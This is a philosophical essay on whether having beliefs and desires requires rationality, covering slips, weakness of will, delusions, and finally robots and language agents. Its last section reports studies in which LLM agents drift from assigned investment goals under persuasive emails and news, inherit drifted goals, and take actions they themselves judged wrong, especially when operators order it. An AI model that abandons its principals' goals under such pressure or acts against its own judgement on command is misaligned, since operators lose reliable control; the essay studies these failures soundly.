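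Amaya, in *Out of Habit*, argues that an intention still guides a slip. His main example is the 2009 killing of Oscar Grant, whom a police officer, Johannes Mehserle, shot on a station platform in Oakland, California. The prosecution argued that the killing was intentional. Mehserle claimed that he had meant to use his taser, and a court convicted him of manslaughter. Amaya relies on the court record and treats the shooting as a slip. Mehserle had warned Grant that he would use the taser. He moved back first, which suits a taser because it does not work at very close range, and he pulled the trigger only once, although the police train officers to fire a gun two or three times. But he drew from his right holster, where he kept his gun, a movement he had practised for many more hours than drawing the taser.

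On this account, Mehserle's intention shaped much of what he did, and he would have acted differently if he had intended something else. By contrast, Davidson describes a climber who intends to let go of the rope that holds his partner, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he loosens his grip. The intention causes the movement, but the climber isn't carrying out the intention. Someone who pours orange juice on her cereal is carrying out an intention, since she reaches for a carton, opens it and pours from it, all because she wants something on her cereal.

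But she wanted milk, so what she does also goes against her intention. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, defines a slip as an error of performance in which the agent violates her own governing intention. The best evidence that she still has the intention is that she has not changed her mind and will be annoyed as soon as she sees the juice. The two claims are compatible because an intention leaves many details open, which the agent has to fill in from what she knows. Amaya argues that in a slip only some of this knowledge becomes active, enough to exclude absurd ways of carrying out the intention but not every wrong one.

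In another of Amaya's examples, someone who has just moved house returns the rental truck and then drives to her old home. She probably knew where she lived but was not using the knowledge. If a false belief explained her mistake, she would have to believe for the whole journey that she still lived at her old home, although she had spent the day moving out. A momentary false belief is much more plausible in the cereal case, because the person may have mistaken one carton for the other.

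Another objection is that rationality concerns only what one decides to do, and a slip is a failure of execution. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished mistakes in judgement from mistakes in performance, a distinction that Frost (2012) develops into an account of intentional action. If a man has butter on his shopping list and comes home with margarine, nothing is wrong with the list. Similarly, nothing was wrong with the robot's plan to turn left.

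The objection holds for some failures of execution. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, the result goes against what she wants, but nobody would call the stroke irrational, because she chose a good shot and executed it badly. The robot, by contrast, executed its right turn smoothly and accurately, but turning right was the wrong thing to do given its own map and goal. The driver likewise drives competently to the wrong house. So the driver's slip, unlike the missed shot, seems to count as an irrational action in the strict sense.

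This is a milder charge than irrationality usually suggests. Amaya denies that people who slip are irrational in the sense of having in mind a reason to do otherwise. He also thinks they act for a reason of a kind, because the habit they follow is reasonable to have. If nine in ten of the robot's deliveries go to Ward 2, a routine of turning right is usually correct and leaves the planner free for other work. Di Nucci goes further, claiming that people who act mindlessly are fully rational, although they neither deliberate nor are aware of what they are doing. That may be true when the habit suits what they want. But a reasonable habit can produce an unreasonable action, and the routine of turning right doesn't justify taking Ward 4's insulin to Ward 2.

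### Slips and weakness of will

The woman on the station platform knew she would miss her train if she stopped to answer the phone. Suppose she had instead ignored the phone but, deep in thought, hurried to her train's usual platform rather than the one it was leaving from that day. She would still have missed the train, but because of a slip rather than the weakness of will she showed in stopping for the phone.

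One can often tell a slip from a deliberate act by how the person responds to a reminder. If Fred has left his umbrella behind absent-mindedly and his neighbour points this out, he will go back for it. If he has left it behind because it is pink, the neighbour is telling him something he already knows. Amaya notes that becoming aware of an imminent slip is usually enough to prevent it. This also distinguishes slips from the Stroop effect, in which a printed word such as "red" interferes with people's attempts to name the colour of its ink. Knowing about the interference does not get rid of it.

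A person who slips is still trying to do something else, whereas a weak-willed person intends to do what she is doing. Mylopoulos gives the example of someone who planned to take out the rubbish after dinner but lies down on the couch with a book. She acts against her earlier intention by following a new one. Following the philosopher Richard Holton, Mylopoulos calls her irresolute. She is also akratic if she still judges, while reading, that she ought to take the rubbish out now, but not if she has changed her mind about what is best.

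The robot can slip, but it cannot be weak-willed, because it cannot judge one option better and then decide on another. Its planner always takes the most important delivery and chooses the quickest route. To be weak-willed, it would need a decision-making component that can depart from the planner's ranking while that ranking still stands. Humans seem to have something like this, and perturbance may be one of its triggers. Someone who has given up smoking may think about cigarettes so often that she loses her place in a recipe and adds the salt twice. If she then buys a packet, still convinced that she shouldn't, the same craving has caused both an unintended slip and an intentional act of weakness.

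## Whether breakdowns refute the rationality requirement

Martin insulted his brother-in-law, Smith held a lit match near a petrol tank, and a woman who had just moved house drove to her old address. Each acted against beliefs and desires they still had. The table shows how these three kinds of failure affect the five versions of the rationality requirement. Version 4, the claim about design, appears in two forms because the failures affect them differently.

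| Version | Impulses | Failures of memory | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every action is rational. | Martin's remark refutes it. | Smith's match refutes it. | The drive to the old house refutes it. |
| 2. Most actions are rational. | An oversensitive reflex may refute it. | It survives. | It survives. |
| 3. Some actions are rational. | It survives. | It survives. | It survives. |
| 4, strict. The agent would always act rationally if nothing malfunctioned. | Normal impulses refute it. | Normal forgetting refutes it. | Normal habits refute it. |
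| 4, weak. Some component has the job of choosing actions based on beliefs and desires. | It survives. | It survives. | It survives. |
| 5. An interpreter has to assume rationality. | It survives. | It survives. | It survives. |

The strict form of version 4 fails because nothing had malfunctioned in these people. A quick temper, a memory divided into files and habits are all normal. Version 5 still holds because, as Davidson argued, we can identify irrationality only against a background of rationality.

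Version 2 is harder to assess. Rare failures don't refute it, so a critic needs an example of an agent that keeps its beliefs while acting against them most of the time. The best example is the hospital robot with the oversensitive collision reflex, but a defender of version 2 will deny that this robot has beliefs.

Memory loss and distraction are weaker candidates for a counterexample. Memory loss severe enough to spoil most of an agent's actions would probably destroy her beliefs too, as it did with Mrs T. Slips caused by distraction depend on habits that usually work. A woman who moved to a country where every tap, switch and traffic lane was the other way round might slip for most of her first morning, but she would soon learn new habits.

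### Wrong change at a lemonade stand

Dennett defends the requirement by arguing that beliefs and desires cannot explain a lapse in rationality, so we have to explain it from the design stance or the physical stance. Stich challenges this with the example of a neighbourhood boy who runs a lemonade stand and gives Stich two cents too little in change. According to Dennett, when someone does not act as we predicted, we first suppose that they lacked some information or had unusual goals, and only later question their rationality. Stich says he would suppose that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

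Jago reports that Dennett replied by asking what there is to explain. If the boy miscalculated, or his brain briefly malfunctioned, then no beliefs and desires make sense of the mistake, and we should not look for any. The intentional stance fails at that moment but then works again. In "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), Dennett adds that we can still predict what the boy will do when his customer points out the mistake. He will be surprised, because he thought the change was right, and he will blush and hand over the two cents, because he doesn't want to cheat anyone.

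This is a good account of an isolated lapse, but Dennett had also made a stronger claim. He wrote that when a person holds irrational beliefs, there is no coherent description of the situation in terms of beliefs and desires. Stich answers that we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. This seems right, since we can say what the man believed about each cheque, what total he reached and what he then did.

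Dennett also held that the presuppositions of intentional explanation "put prediction of *lapses* in principle beyond its scope". He admitted in a footnote that people do predict lapses, as when a chess player whispers that her opponent will forget about the knight once she moves her queen. He thought such predictions rest on loose generalisations, and that a rigorous version would belong to the design or physical stance. But the player's prediction is about what her opponent knows and will lose track of, so it is hard to see how she could make it without mentioning his beliefs.

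Smithies and colleagues give a simpler example of a prediction that does not depend on rationality. If we know that people blush when they are embarrassed, we can explain why a man goes red when he realises that his trousers have fallen down. Blushing is not a rational response to his belief about his trousers, but the belief still explains it.

Dennett's reply works less well when nothing has malfunctioned. A seven-year-old who cannot yet subtract reliably is not malfunctioning, and Sloman lists unfinished development among the reasons for departures from rationality. Jago accepts the reply for a miscalculation but rejects it for mistakes caused by limited time or memory, such as the hurried chess player's. Moving to the design stance also does not remove the need to mention beliefs, as Smith's mistake shows. Cherniak explains that mistake by how Smith's memory works, but his explanation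 also refers to what Smith believes.

Dennett resisted building human error into the theory of belief. He compared it to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, which would make a game legal if it contained no more than *k* illegal moves. Such a rule would be silly, but two beginners who overlook an illegal move are still playing chess. We can likewise hold believers to strict norms of reasoning without denying that someone who breaks them has beliefs.

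Stich has a different explanation for why some mistakes make us doubt that a person has the beliefs we thought he had. He thinks that when we ascribe beliefs to people, we compare them with ourselves and not with an ideal. He imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto says he had memorised the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would suspect him of lying, because we cannot imagine making that mistake. Yet some of Duncan's participants made a similar mistake when they ignored a sign whose meaning they could state. We may find Otto's excuse incredible partly because we know too little about how people go wrong.

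### Davidson's divided mind

Davidson tries to explain irrational action entirely in terms of beliefs and desires. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), he describes a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, the man thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He judges that going back is not worth the trouble, but he gets off the tram, returns to the park and puts the branch back where he found it.

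The man has a reason for going back, since he wants to protect other walkers. It is harder to explain why he ignores his own judgement that he had better stay on the tram. Davidson answers that the man's desire to deal with the branch makes him ignore it. The desire is a reason for going back, but it is not a reason for ignoring a judgement that already took it into account. So the desire causes a change in his mind without being a reason for that change.

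Such effects are ordinary between two people. Suppose I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there, and you come in to look at it. My desire caused you to want to see the flower, but it was not your reason for wanting to. Davidson proposes that a single mind can contain partly separate divisions that affect one another in this way. Each division is a largely coherent set of beliefs and desires, and divisions can share many of them. An irrational action occurs when a state in one division causes something in another without being a reason for it.

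This proposal does not treat irrationality as a malfunction, so it is easier to reconcile than Dennett's with Sloman's point that some departures from rationality come from the design itself. It fits Martin's case well, because his desire to wound his brother-in-law overcame a judgement that he never gave up. It fits the driver's case badly, because she has no set of attitudes that favours going to her old house, only a habit of turning the wheel at certain corners. Davidson holds that when the cause is not mental, the result is non-rational rather than irrational, so he could say that her drive was not irrational. But she knew where she lived and drove competently to a place she did not want to go, so it is odd to class her drive with non-rational events such as a sneeze.

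The divisions also make it less clear whether the whole agent has to be rational or only each division. Suppose a woman's mind has two divisions that take control in alternate hours. One wants above all to reach Edinburgh, and the other wants to reach London. She spends the day changing trains at York. Each change makes sense given what the division in control wants, yet hardly anything she does serves what she wants overall. If it is enough for each division to be coherent, Davidson has given up version 2 as a claim about the whole agent. Otherwise, he needs to say how coherent the divisions must be with each other.

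### Competence and performance

A defender of the rationality requirement can also set aside errors of performance and say that only competence matters. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments could never show normal people's competence to be irrational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. We justify the norms of reasoning by finding the simplest principles that fit most of people's intuitions about which inferences are good.
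2. Psychologists describe people's competence by finding the simplest principles that fit the same intuitions.
3. So the norms of reasoning and the principles of human competence are the same.

Cohen models this on grammar. English speakers often produce ungrammatical sentences when they are tired or interrupted, but nobody concludes that their knowledge of English is defective. Stich thinks the comparison counts against Cohen. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, so Stich sees no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. If people's competences differ, Cohen has to say whose competence sets the norms. It cannot be each person's own, because then any stupid inference would be correct for someone whose competence permitted it. It cannot be the majority's either, because most people probably ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually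 good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one, and ignoring it is bad reasoning.

The evidence from Wason's selection task is mixed. In one group of 128 university students, only five chose the right cards. In another experiment, 22 out of 24 participants correctly tested the rule that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp. This supports Cohen to some extent, because it suggests that people can reason with "if" and that unfamiliar material gets in their way. But some participants defended their mistakes when corrected, which people do not usually do after a slip of the tongue. After these participants had chosen only one card, the experimenters uncovered another that broke the rule. Many agreed that it broke the rule but still insisted that they had needed to see only the card they had chosen.

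Cohen's claim that competence is perfect is therefore hard to believe, but an approximate version is much more plausible. According to Smithies and colleagues, even the most pessimistic psychologists of reasoning think people use rules of thumb that often give sensible answers. The most optimistic think people evolved special abilities for tasks such as detecting cheats, but accept that these abilities fail on many modern problems. So the experiments do not count against requiring only an approximately rational competence.

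Sloman's objection applies to how one draws the distinction between competence and performance. Smith's failure counts as an error of performance because it came from his memory, and the driver's does because it came from her attention. But the limits of memory and attention are part of how people are built. To call Smith's competence rational, one has to separate his ability to reason from the memory that supplies it with beliefs.

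One can do this for the hospital robot by pointing to its planner. But calling the robot competent on that basis adds little to the claim that it satisfies the weak form of version 4, which sets no minimum for how often the robot must act rationally.

### How much can fail

Suppose that impulses, memory failures and distractions can each spoil an action, and that the three occur independently. The figures for the two agents below are invented.

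| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that an impulse spoils | 5% | 50% |
| Actions that a memory failure spoils | 10% | 50% |
| Actions that a distraction spoils | 10% | 50% |
| Actions that escape all three | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 77% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% |

The first agent is recognisable as an ordinary person having a bad day. The second does what its beliefs and desires favour only one time in eight, even though no single source of breakdown affects more than half of its actions.

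In real agents, these failures are unlikely to be independent, because tiredness probably makes all of them more common. For the first agent, the amount of overlap makes little difference: 75 per cent of its actions would be free of failures if the failures never coincided, and 90 per cent if they coincided as often as possible. For the second agent, the figure could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. So we cannot work out how rational an agent is by examining each of its weaknesses separately.

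On the view that rationality is required, the second agent probably has no beliefs or desires. Dennett counts as a believer anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts, and here the strategy would fail seven times out of eight. He would presumably treat the agent as he thinks we occasionally treat the insane, by giving up the intentional stance and looking for patterns in how it responds. But one could argue on Dennett's own terms that the agent does have beliefs. If it could do a thousand different things at any moment, a strategy that predicts the right one an eighth of the time does far better than guessing. Davidson would ask how well the agent's other attitudes fit together, for instance whether it regrets the actions that go wrong.

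Those who require only a minimum of rationality could disagree about the second agent. One action in eight certainly meets Cherniak's requirement of "some", but he also requires an agent to refrain from enough inappropriate actions, and this one refrains from few. Lewis takes the threshold from folk psychology. An agent must be rational enough for us to predict and explain its behaviour reliably in the ordinary way, and the second agent probably is not. Lewis later allowed, however, that an individual can have a belief because its internal state is of a kind that normally plays that belief's role in its species. So if most of the second agent's species resembled the first agent, Lewis could credit the second with beliefs.

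On the view that architecture decides whether an agent has beliefs and desires, the answer depends on what the failures do inside the agent, and the figure of 12.5 per cent does not settle it. Impulses and distractions can spoil half the agent's actions without altering anything it has stored. A memory failure may stop the agent from finding a belief when it needs it, in which case the belief is still there and will guide some later action. But if the failure overwrites half of the agent's entries at random every hour, few of them will last long enough to guide any action. Sloman could therefore say that one agent with these failure rates has beliefs and desires and that another with the same rates has hardly any.

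Sloman's view has an advantage here because it can distinguish between two agents that fail equally often if only one would act sensibly once repaired.

### Delusions as evidence

Some psychiatric patients hold beliefs that seem almost immune to evidence. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, typically a spouse or relative, and people with Cotard delusion say that they are dead. Smithies and colleagues use such cases to set out three claims that cannot all be true:

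1. Delusions are beliefs.
2. If delusions are beliefs, they violate even minimal standards of rationality.
3. All beliefs are at least minimally rational.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2010), rejects the third claim. She argues that delusions are beliefs because they function much as other beliefs do. Patients assert them with apparent sincerity, sometimes defend them with evidence, and sometimes act on them, for example by attacking the supposed impostor. Patients also reason from their delusions. One patient with Cotard delusion, who believed he was dead, concluded from the heat on a visit to South Africa that he must be in hell.

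Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reject the first claim. In *Recreative Minds* (2002), they propose that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. This would explain why many people with Capgras delusion show no concern for the missing spouse and live contentedly with the "impostor". If such a patient really believed that someone had abducted his wife, and wanted her to be safe, his inaction would be irrational in the strict sense, because it would go against his beliefs and desires. A patient who attacks the impostor, by contrast, may be acting rationally on an irrational belief. But the proposal fits the second patient less well, and the inference about hell looks more like belief than imagining.

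One could also reject the second claim by arguing that delusions are reasonable responses to strange experiences. The psychologist Brendan Maher defended a view of this kind. People with Capgras delusion may recognise a face without the usual feeling of familiarity. But a brain injury would explain the missing feeling far better than an impostor would. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also lack this response to familiar faces, but they do not develop the delusion. Something must also have gone wrong in how people with Capgras delusion form or evaluate beliefs.

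Smithies and colleagues reject the second claim for a different reason. Bortolotti says that beliefs must be sensitive to evidence, connected with other beliefs and manifest in behaviour. But these connections have to make at least a little sense. If a patient's delusion that he was dead led him only to hum and to believe that Paris is in France, we would have no reason on these grounds to call the delusion a belief. Bortolotti's own case for calling delusions beliefs therefore relies on a minimal rationality requirement. She also holds that delusions differ only in degree from superstition, prejudice and self-deception. If so, delusions refute only versions of the requirement that ordinary irrationality already refutes.

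This criticism seems right. Delusions are good evidence that a person can have a belief that fits the evidence very badly. But people with these delusions usually reason well enough about other things, so their cases give little support to the claim that someone could have beliefs without any rationality.

### From delusions to madmen

Smithies and colleagues nevertheless think the minimal requirement is false. Since no actual patient refutes it, they argue in three steps from imaginary patients.

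They start with the Capgras patients who do nothing about the supposed impostor. We still take these patients to believe what they say, because they say it with conviction. Next, they imagine a patient with "super-Capgras" delusion. He feels utterly convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, but the feeling has no basis in evidence and plays no sensible part in what he infers, does or says. Finally, they imagine that all his convictions are like this, and that he belongs to a species of such madmen. They see no principled point at which to stop attributing beliefs, so they conclude that even the madmen have them.

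The last case can differ from the first even if there is no sharp stopping point between them, just as a bald man differs from a man with a full head of hair even though there is no sharp line between the two. Smithies and colleagues also argue that the cases are alike because the feeling of conviction stays the same throughout. This argument again depends on whether that feeling is enough for belief.

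The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel denies that it is. He thinks that to believe something is to have many dispositions, including dispositions to act and reason in certain ways. His example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions and judgements of individuals are consistently racist. He calls this an "in-between" case, in which there is no definite answer to whether she believes what she says. Smithies and colleagues reply that she says it because she believes it, though she also has conflicting beliefs. That reply is natural in Juliet's case, but it relies on what her belief leads her to say, and the madman's conviction does not sensibly lead him to say anything.

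The madman is also a poor example of an agent who acts irrationally. In one version of the story, his convictions have no effects, so his movements go against his beliefs only in the way that the anarchic hand went against the wishes of the woman at dinner. Most people would not call those movements his actions. So even if he has beliefs, he does not show that an agent could *act* on its beliefs and desires yet always be irrational.

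### Concepts without a sharp boundary

Sloman responds to such cases differently, arguing that words like "belief" and "consciousness" express cluster concepts, which refer to loose collections of capacities. Such a concept clearly applies to something with nearly all the capacities in its collection and clearly does not apply to something with none. Ordinary usage does not settle the cases in between, because people never needed it to. Sloman recommends asking which capacities such a thing has, what architecture they require and what difference each makes, rather than whether it *really* has beliefs.

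This advice helps with the Capgras patient who ignores the impostor. He can state that his wife is missing, defend the claim and remember it the next day, but it does not lead him to look for her. Once we have described and explained this pattern, it is not clear what more we would learn by finding out whether he believes she is missing. Schwitzgebel argues differently, but he also thinks that some questions about belief have no definite answer.

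The advice does not settle whether rationality is one of the things that belief requires. To see why, suppose that the cluster for belief contains five capacities:

- The senses can update the state.
- Memory can preserve it.
- Inference can combine it with other states.
- Planning can use it to choose actions.
- The agent can report it.

Of the five capacities, inference and planning most obviously involve rationality. If any three of the five are enough for belief, then a talking weather station that measures, stores and announces the temperature has beliefs, although it neither infers nor plans. If belief requires at least four, then every believer must be able to infer or plan, and so must have at least some capacity for rational thought or action.

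So a cluster concept can include a weak rationality requirement even if no single capacity is necessary. Sloman can reply that nothing fixes the required number of capacities at three or four, and that we may choose whichever concept is more useful. For agents near the boundary, this reply sets the question aside, perhaps rightly. But few people would say that the weather station believes it is cold, which suggests that inference and planning matter considerably to the ordinary concept of belief.

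## Robots and language agents that act irrationally

People often say that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to get to the kitchen. Researchers who study how people think about robots often describe such talk as the intentional stance, Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects that their studies test whether people attribute mental states to a robot but not whether people expect it to act rationally on those states, though the intentional stance involves both.

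### Attributing a mind without attributing rationality

The objection would fail if attributing mental states to a robot always involved attributing rationality to it too. Datteri therefore argues that people can attribute either one to a robot without the other.

Researchers can treat a system as rational without assuming that it has a mind. In a method that the psychologist John Anderson proposed, called rational analysis, they first specify the system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computing power. They then work out which behaviour would best serve the goal and predict that the system will behave that way. They can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range without supposing that it wants to do so.

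Now suppose an observer thinks that the vacuum cleaner believes its battery is low, believes the docking station is in the kitchen, and wants to recharge. These attributions do not predict anything until the observer adds a rule that connects them with behaviour. Datteri considers several possible rules:

- The robot does whatever is most rational given its beliefs and desires.
- It does whatever is least rational.
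- If it wants to recharge and believes the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room.
- If it believes "*q*" and "if *p* then *q*", it comes to believe "*p*".

An observer takes Dennett's intentional stance only when using the first rule. The rule about rooms usually yields the same predictions, but an observer can apply it without any idea of what rationality is. The last rule is the same fallacy as inferring that there are burglars because dogs are barking, but an observer can still use it to make predictions. Datteri suggests that ordinary people may well think of robots this way, as machines whose beliefs and desires produce behaviour mechanically.

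The two approaches can lead to different expectations when something unexpected happens. If someone has left a bin in front of the docking station, an observer who assumes rationality will expect the robot to look for a way round it. An observer who relies on the rule about rooms has no basis for expecting this, because the rule doesn't cover bins. So people who attribute the same beliefs and desires to a robot can expect it to behave differently, which matters if they are deciding whether to step in front of a self-driving car.

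Datteri's argument is convincing for the rule about rooms but less convincing for the rule that the robot does whatever is least rational. As with the perverse rule considered in connection with Newell, an observer could instead attribute the opposite desires to the robot. Beliefs and desires are therefore easier to attribute without assuming rationality than while assuming complete irrationality.

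### What the robot studies measure

The most elaborate questionnaire in this field is InStance, which Serena Marchesi and her colleagues published in 2019. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scenario, iCub is playing cards with a man. He looks away, and iCub leans towards his cards and then moves back. Participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". The researchers convert each answer to a number from 0 to 100, where higher numbers are more mentalistic, and average the results. In their first study, the answers leaned somewhat towards the non-mentalistic descriptions, but participants also gave some mentalistic ones.

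Two participants may both choose the description about cheating, though one expects iCub to use what it saw to win the game and the other expects it to play badly despite having seen the cards. Their identical answers to the questionnaire don't show whether either of them thinks iCub is rational. Datteri also doubts that all of the supposedly non-mentalistic descriptions avoid attributing mental states. One is "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements", and a robot that tracks a hand arguably has an internal representation of where the hand is.

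Datteri finds a better model in a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues with 12-month-old infants. One group repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path round an obstacle to reach a target. Another group saw the ball take the same path with no obstacle in the way. The experimenters then removed the obstacle for both groups. Infants who had seen the ball go round it were more surprised when the ball took the curved path again than when it went straight, although they had seen the curved path before. They apparently expected the ball to take the shortest route available. This notion of rationality is narrow, but it lets an experimenter test for the expectation that mentalistic descriptions leave out.

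Such experiments, however well designed, can only show how people see robots. In one study, participants were more inclined to prefer an intentional description of a motorised wheelchair when it reacted to events around it than when it moved periodically. A simple reflex could produce those reactions. Even for an interpretationist, whether the wheelchair has beliefs depends on how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, not on how many people adopt that stance.

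For the same reason, Datteri's independence claim does not refute the rationality requirement. A child can coherently say that her doll is hungry and stubbornly refuses to eat, but we can't conclude anything from this about what dolls can want.

### Beliefs and desires in language agents

A language model is a neural network trained to generate text in response to text. A language agent combines a language model with other components, such as a memory, a planner and tools for acting on its surroundings. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents in *AI Wellbeing*. Their main example is a group of agents that researchers placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023.

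The program records each Smallville agent's observations in a file, in English. The language model rates how important each memory is and picks out those relevant to the present situation. It also draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

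Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the main theories of belief and desire to this agent. On a dispositional theory such as Stalnaker's, its invitations and questions are evidence that it wants to hold the party, because they suggest that it is disposed to bring the party about. An interpretationist can point out that little would unify these conversations if the agent didn't have the goal of holding a party.

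Representational theories require more of the agent's internal workings. On Fodor's version, beliefs and desires must have content, have causal powers, and largely conform to common-sense generalisations about them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in the agent's file meet all three conditions, because they mean something, they affect what the agent does, and one can predict its behaviour by reasoning from them.

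Other theories are less favourable to language agents. On Schwitzgebel's theory, a belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at best a borderline believer. Theories that define belief by human psychology may exclude language agents because these agents are built so differently from humans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more cautious about a language model on its own, because it isn't clear that such a model has "stable enough desires" to count as an agent.

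List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, considers the objection that language models have no beliefs because they give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded questions. He replies that a system trained only to predict text might still develop belief-like states, because an accurate picture of the world can help it make predictions. He cites researchers who found that some models have internal representations of places and dates that are robust to changes of wording. This is good evidence that a model can have some stable representations, but it doesn't show that a given answer is based on one, and List accepts that this is largely an empirical matter.

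List, like the realist who compares having a belief to having a virus, treats the success of the intentional stance only as evidence that an agent has beliefs and desires. So when an agent behaves irrationally, he can say that we have less evidence of its beliefs and desires without concluding that it has fewer of them.

### Contradicting a note, dropping a goal

Suppose the agent's file states that the party starts at five, but the agent tells one neighbour that it starts at seven. The agent then gets into a long conversation about an election and doesn't buy the food that day. If it tells everyone else five o'clock and goes shopping the next morning, all the theories on which it has beliefs and desires can treat these mistakes as isolated lapses.

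The theories disagree if the lapses become common. Suppose the time the agent gives depends entirely on how the neighbour words the question. On a dispositional theory, the agent no longer believes that the party starts at five, because it has no general tendency to act as if it did. An interpretationist will agree, since crediting the agent with the belief no longer helps to predict anything. A representationalist can point out that the sentence with "five" in it is still in the file. But Fodor requires beliefs to largely conform to the generalisations of common sense, so even a representationalist can't count a sentence as a belief just because it is still stored.

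A language agent is a more complicated case because it has information in both its notes and its language model. The notes may record that a café closed last week, while the model learned from its training text that the café is open. If the agent suggests meeting there, it contradicts its notes, but it may be acting on what the model learned. It then resembles the hospital robot that had two entries for the same corridor. We can call the suggestion irrational only if the agent has some reason to prefer the note, such as a record that its notes are more recent than the training text.

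The same is true of goals. An agent that stops preparing for the party may have been distracted, adopted a new goal, or never had a stable goal. It acts against its desires only if it was distracted.

### Measuring drift and inconsistency

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well language agents keep to a goal. Each agent managed investments for a fictional company, with standing instructions to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available share served only one of these goals. The agent also received news reports and emails that argued for the opposite goal without directly instructing it to change.

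Arike and colleagues compared the share of its budget that an agent spent on the right investments with the share it spent in an undisturbed run. The drop was the agent's drift score, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent scored 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

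Another test required agents to pursue profit first, as a means to reducing emissions, and then return to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made the wrong purchases in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single meaningless item, and the agents mostly drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased as the examples of nonsense accumulated. So drift seems to depend less on irrelevant text than on a pattern of past behaviour that the agent can copy, much as the woman who had just moved house went back to her old address out of habit. But the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations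 behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

Some of the drift may not have been irrational. In a large majority of runs of the hardest test, the goal GPT-4o mini stated at the end conflicted with its original one. If it had really adopted the new goal, its investments were consistent with it.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found better candidates for irrational action. They ran the same simulation with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds under pressure alone. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and several continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in versions that reason before acting, typically seemed to identify the correct goal but still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal.

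In a longer version in which the goal changed, most models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held, even though the instructions required them to use the whole budget. These agents resemble the participants in Duncan's experiments who could state a rule but neglected it.

Failures of this kind depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suggest this task may have been easier because it mainly involved sorting a queue.

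*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares the moral judgements of a language model, OLMo-3, with its actions. The model took the action it had judged wrong in about 19 per cent of the scenarios tested, and an explicit order from its operator raised this to 58 per cent. The researchers had selected the scenarios partly by how the model acted in them, so the 19 per cent figure does not estimate how often it would do this elsewhere.

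That figure comes from classifying each scenario by what the model did in most runs. A scenario counts as one in which the model followed its judgement even if it acted against that judgement in three runs out of ten. Among scenarios where its stable judgement favoured a permissible action, the model took a forbidden one in 38 per cent of individual runs. When its actions vary between runs of the same scenario, it is hard to tell whether the model is weak-willed or has no settled view. Indecision does not seem to explain everything, however, because a comparison with matched scenarios that had the same noise in its judgements still left an excess of 13 percentage points.

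### Breakdown or no stable state

An agent that states the right goal but pursues the wrong one may have the goal it states, with something preventing it from acting on it. Or there may be no goal behind both its words and its actions, and each may be a separate response to its input. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) points out that a model can assert a conclusion and then deny that its analysis justifies it merely because it has received two different prompts. Two conflicting outputs are therefore not enough to show that an agent believes something it judges unjustified. The conclusion counts as a belief only if the agent uses it as a premise in further reasoning and acts on it. The judgement that the conclusion is unjustified must also have effects, such as making the agent check its work.

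One way to find out is to change the supposed state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. List uses this kind of test to decide whether a mental state makes a difference to an action. The agent should not perform the action if it lacks the state, and should perform it in similar circumstances if it has the state.

Menon and colleagues came close to carrying out this test. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they changed the goal in its standing instructions to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The models that switched were evidently investing according to the stated goal. The others seem to have been guided more by what they had already done, so there is less reason to say that they wanted to reduce emissions and failed. But they may have overlooked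 the new instruction, as people sometimes overlook a sign.

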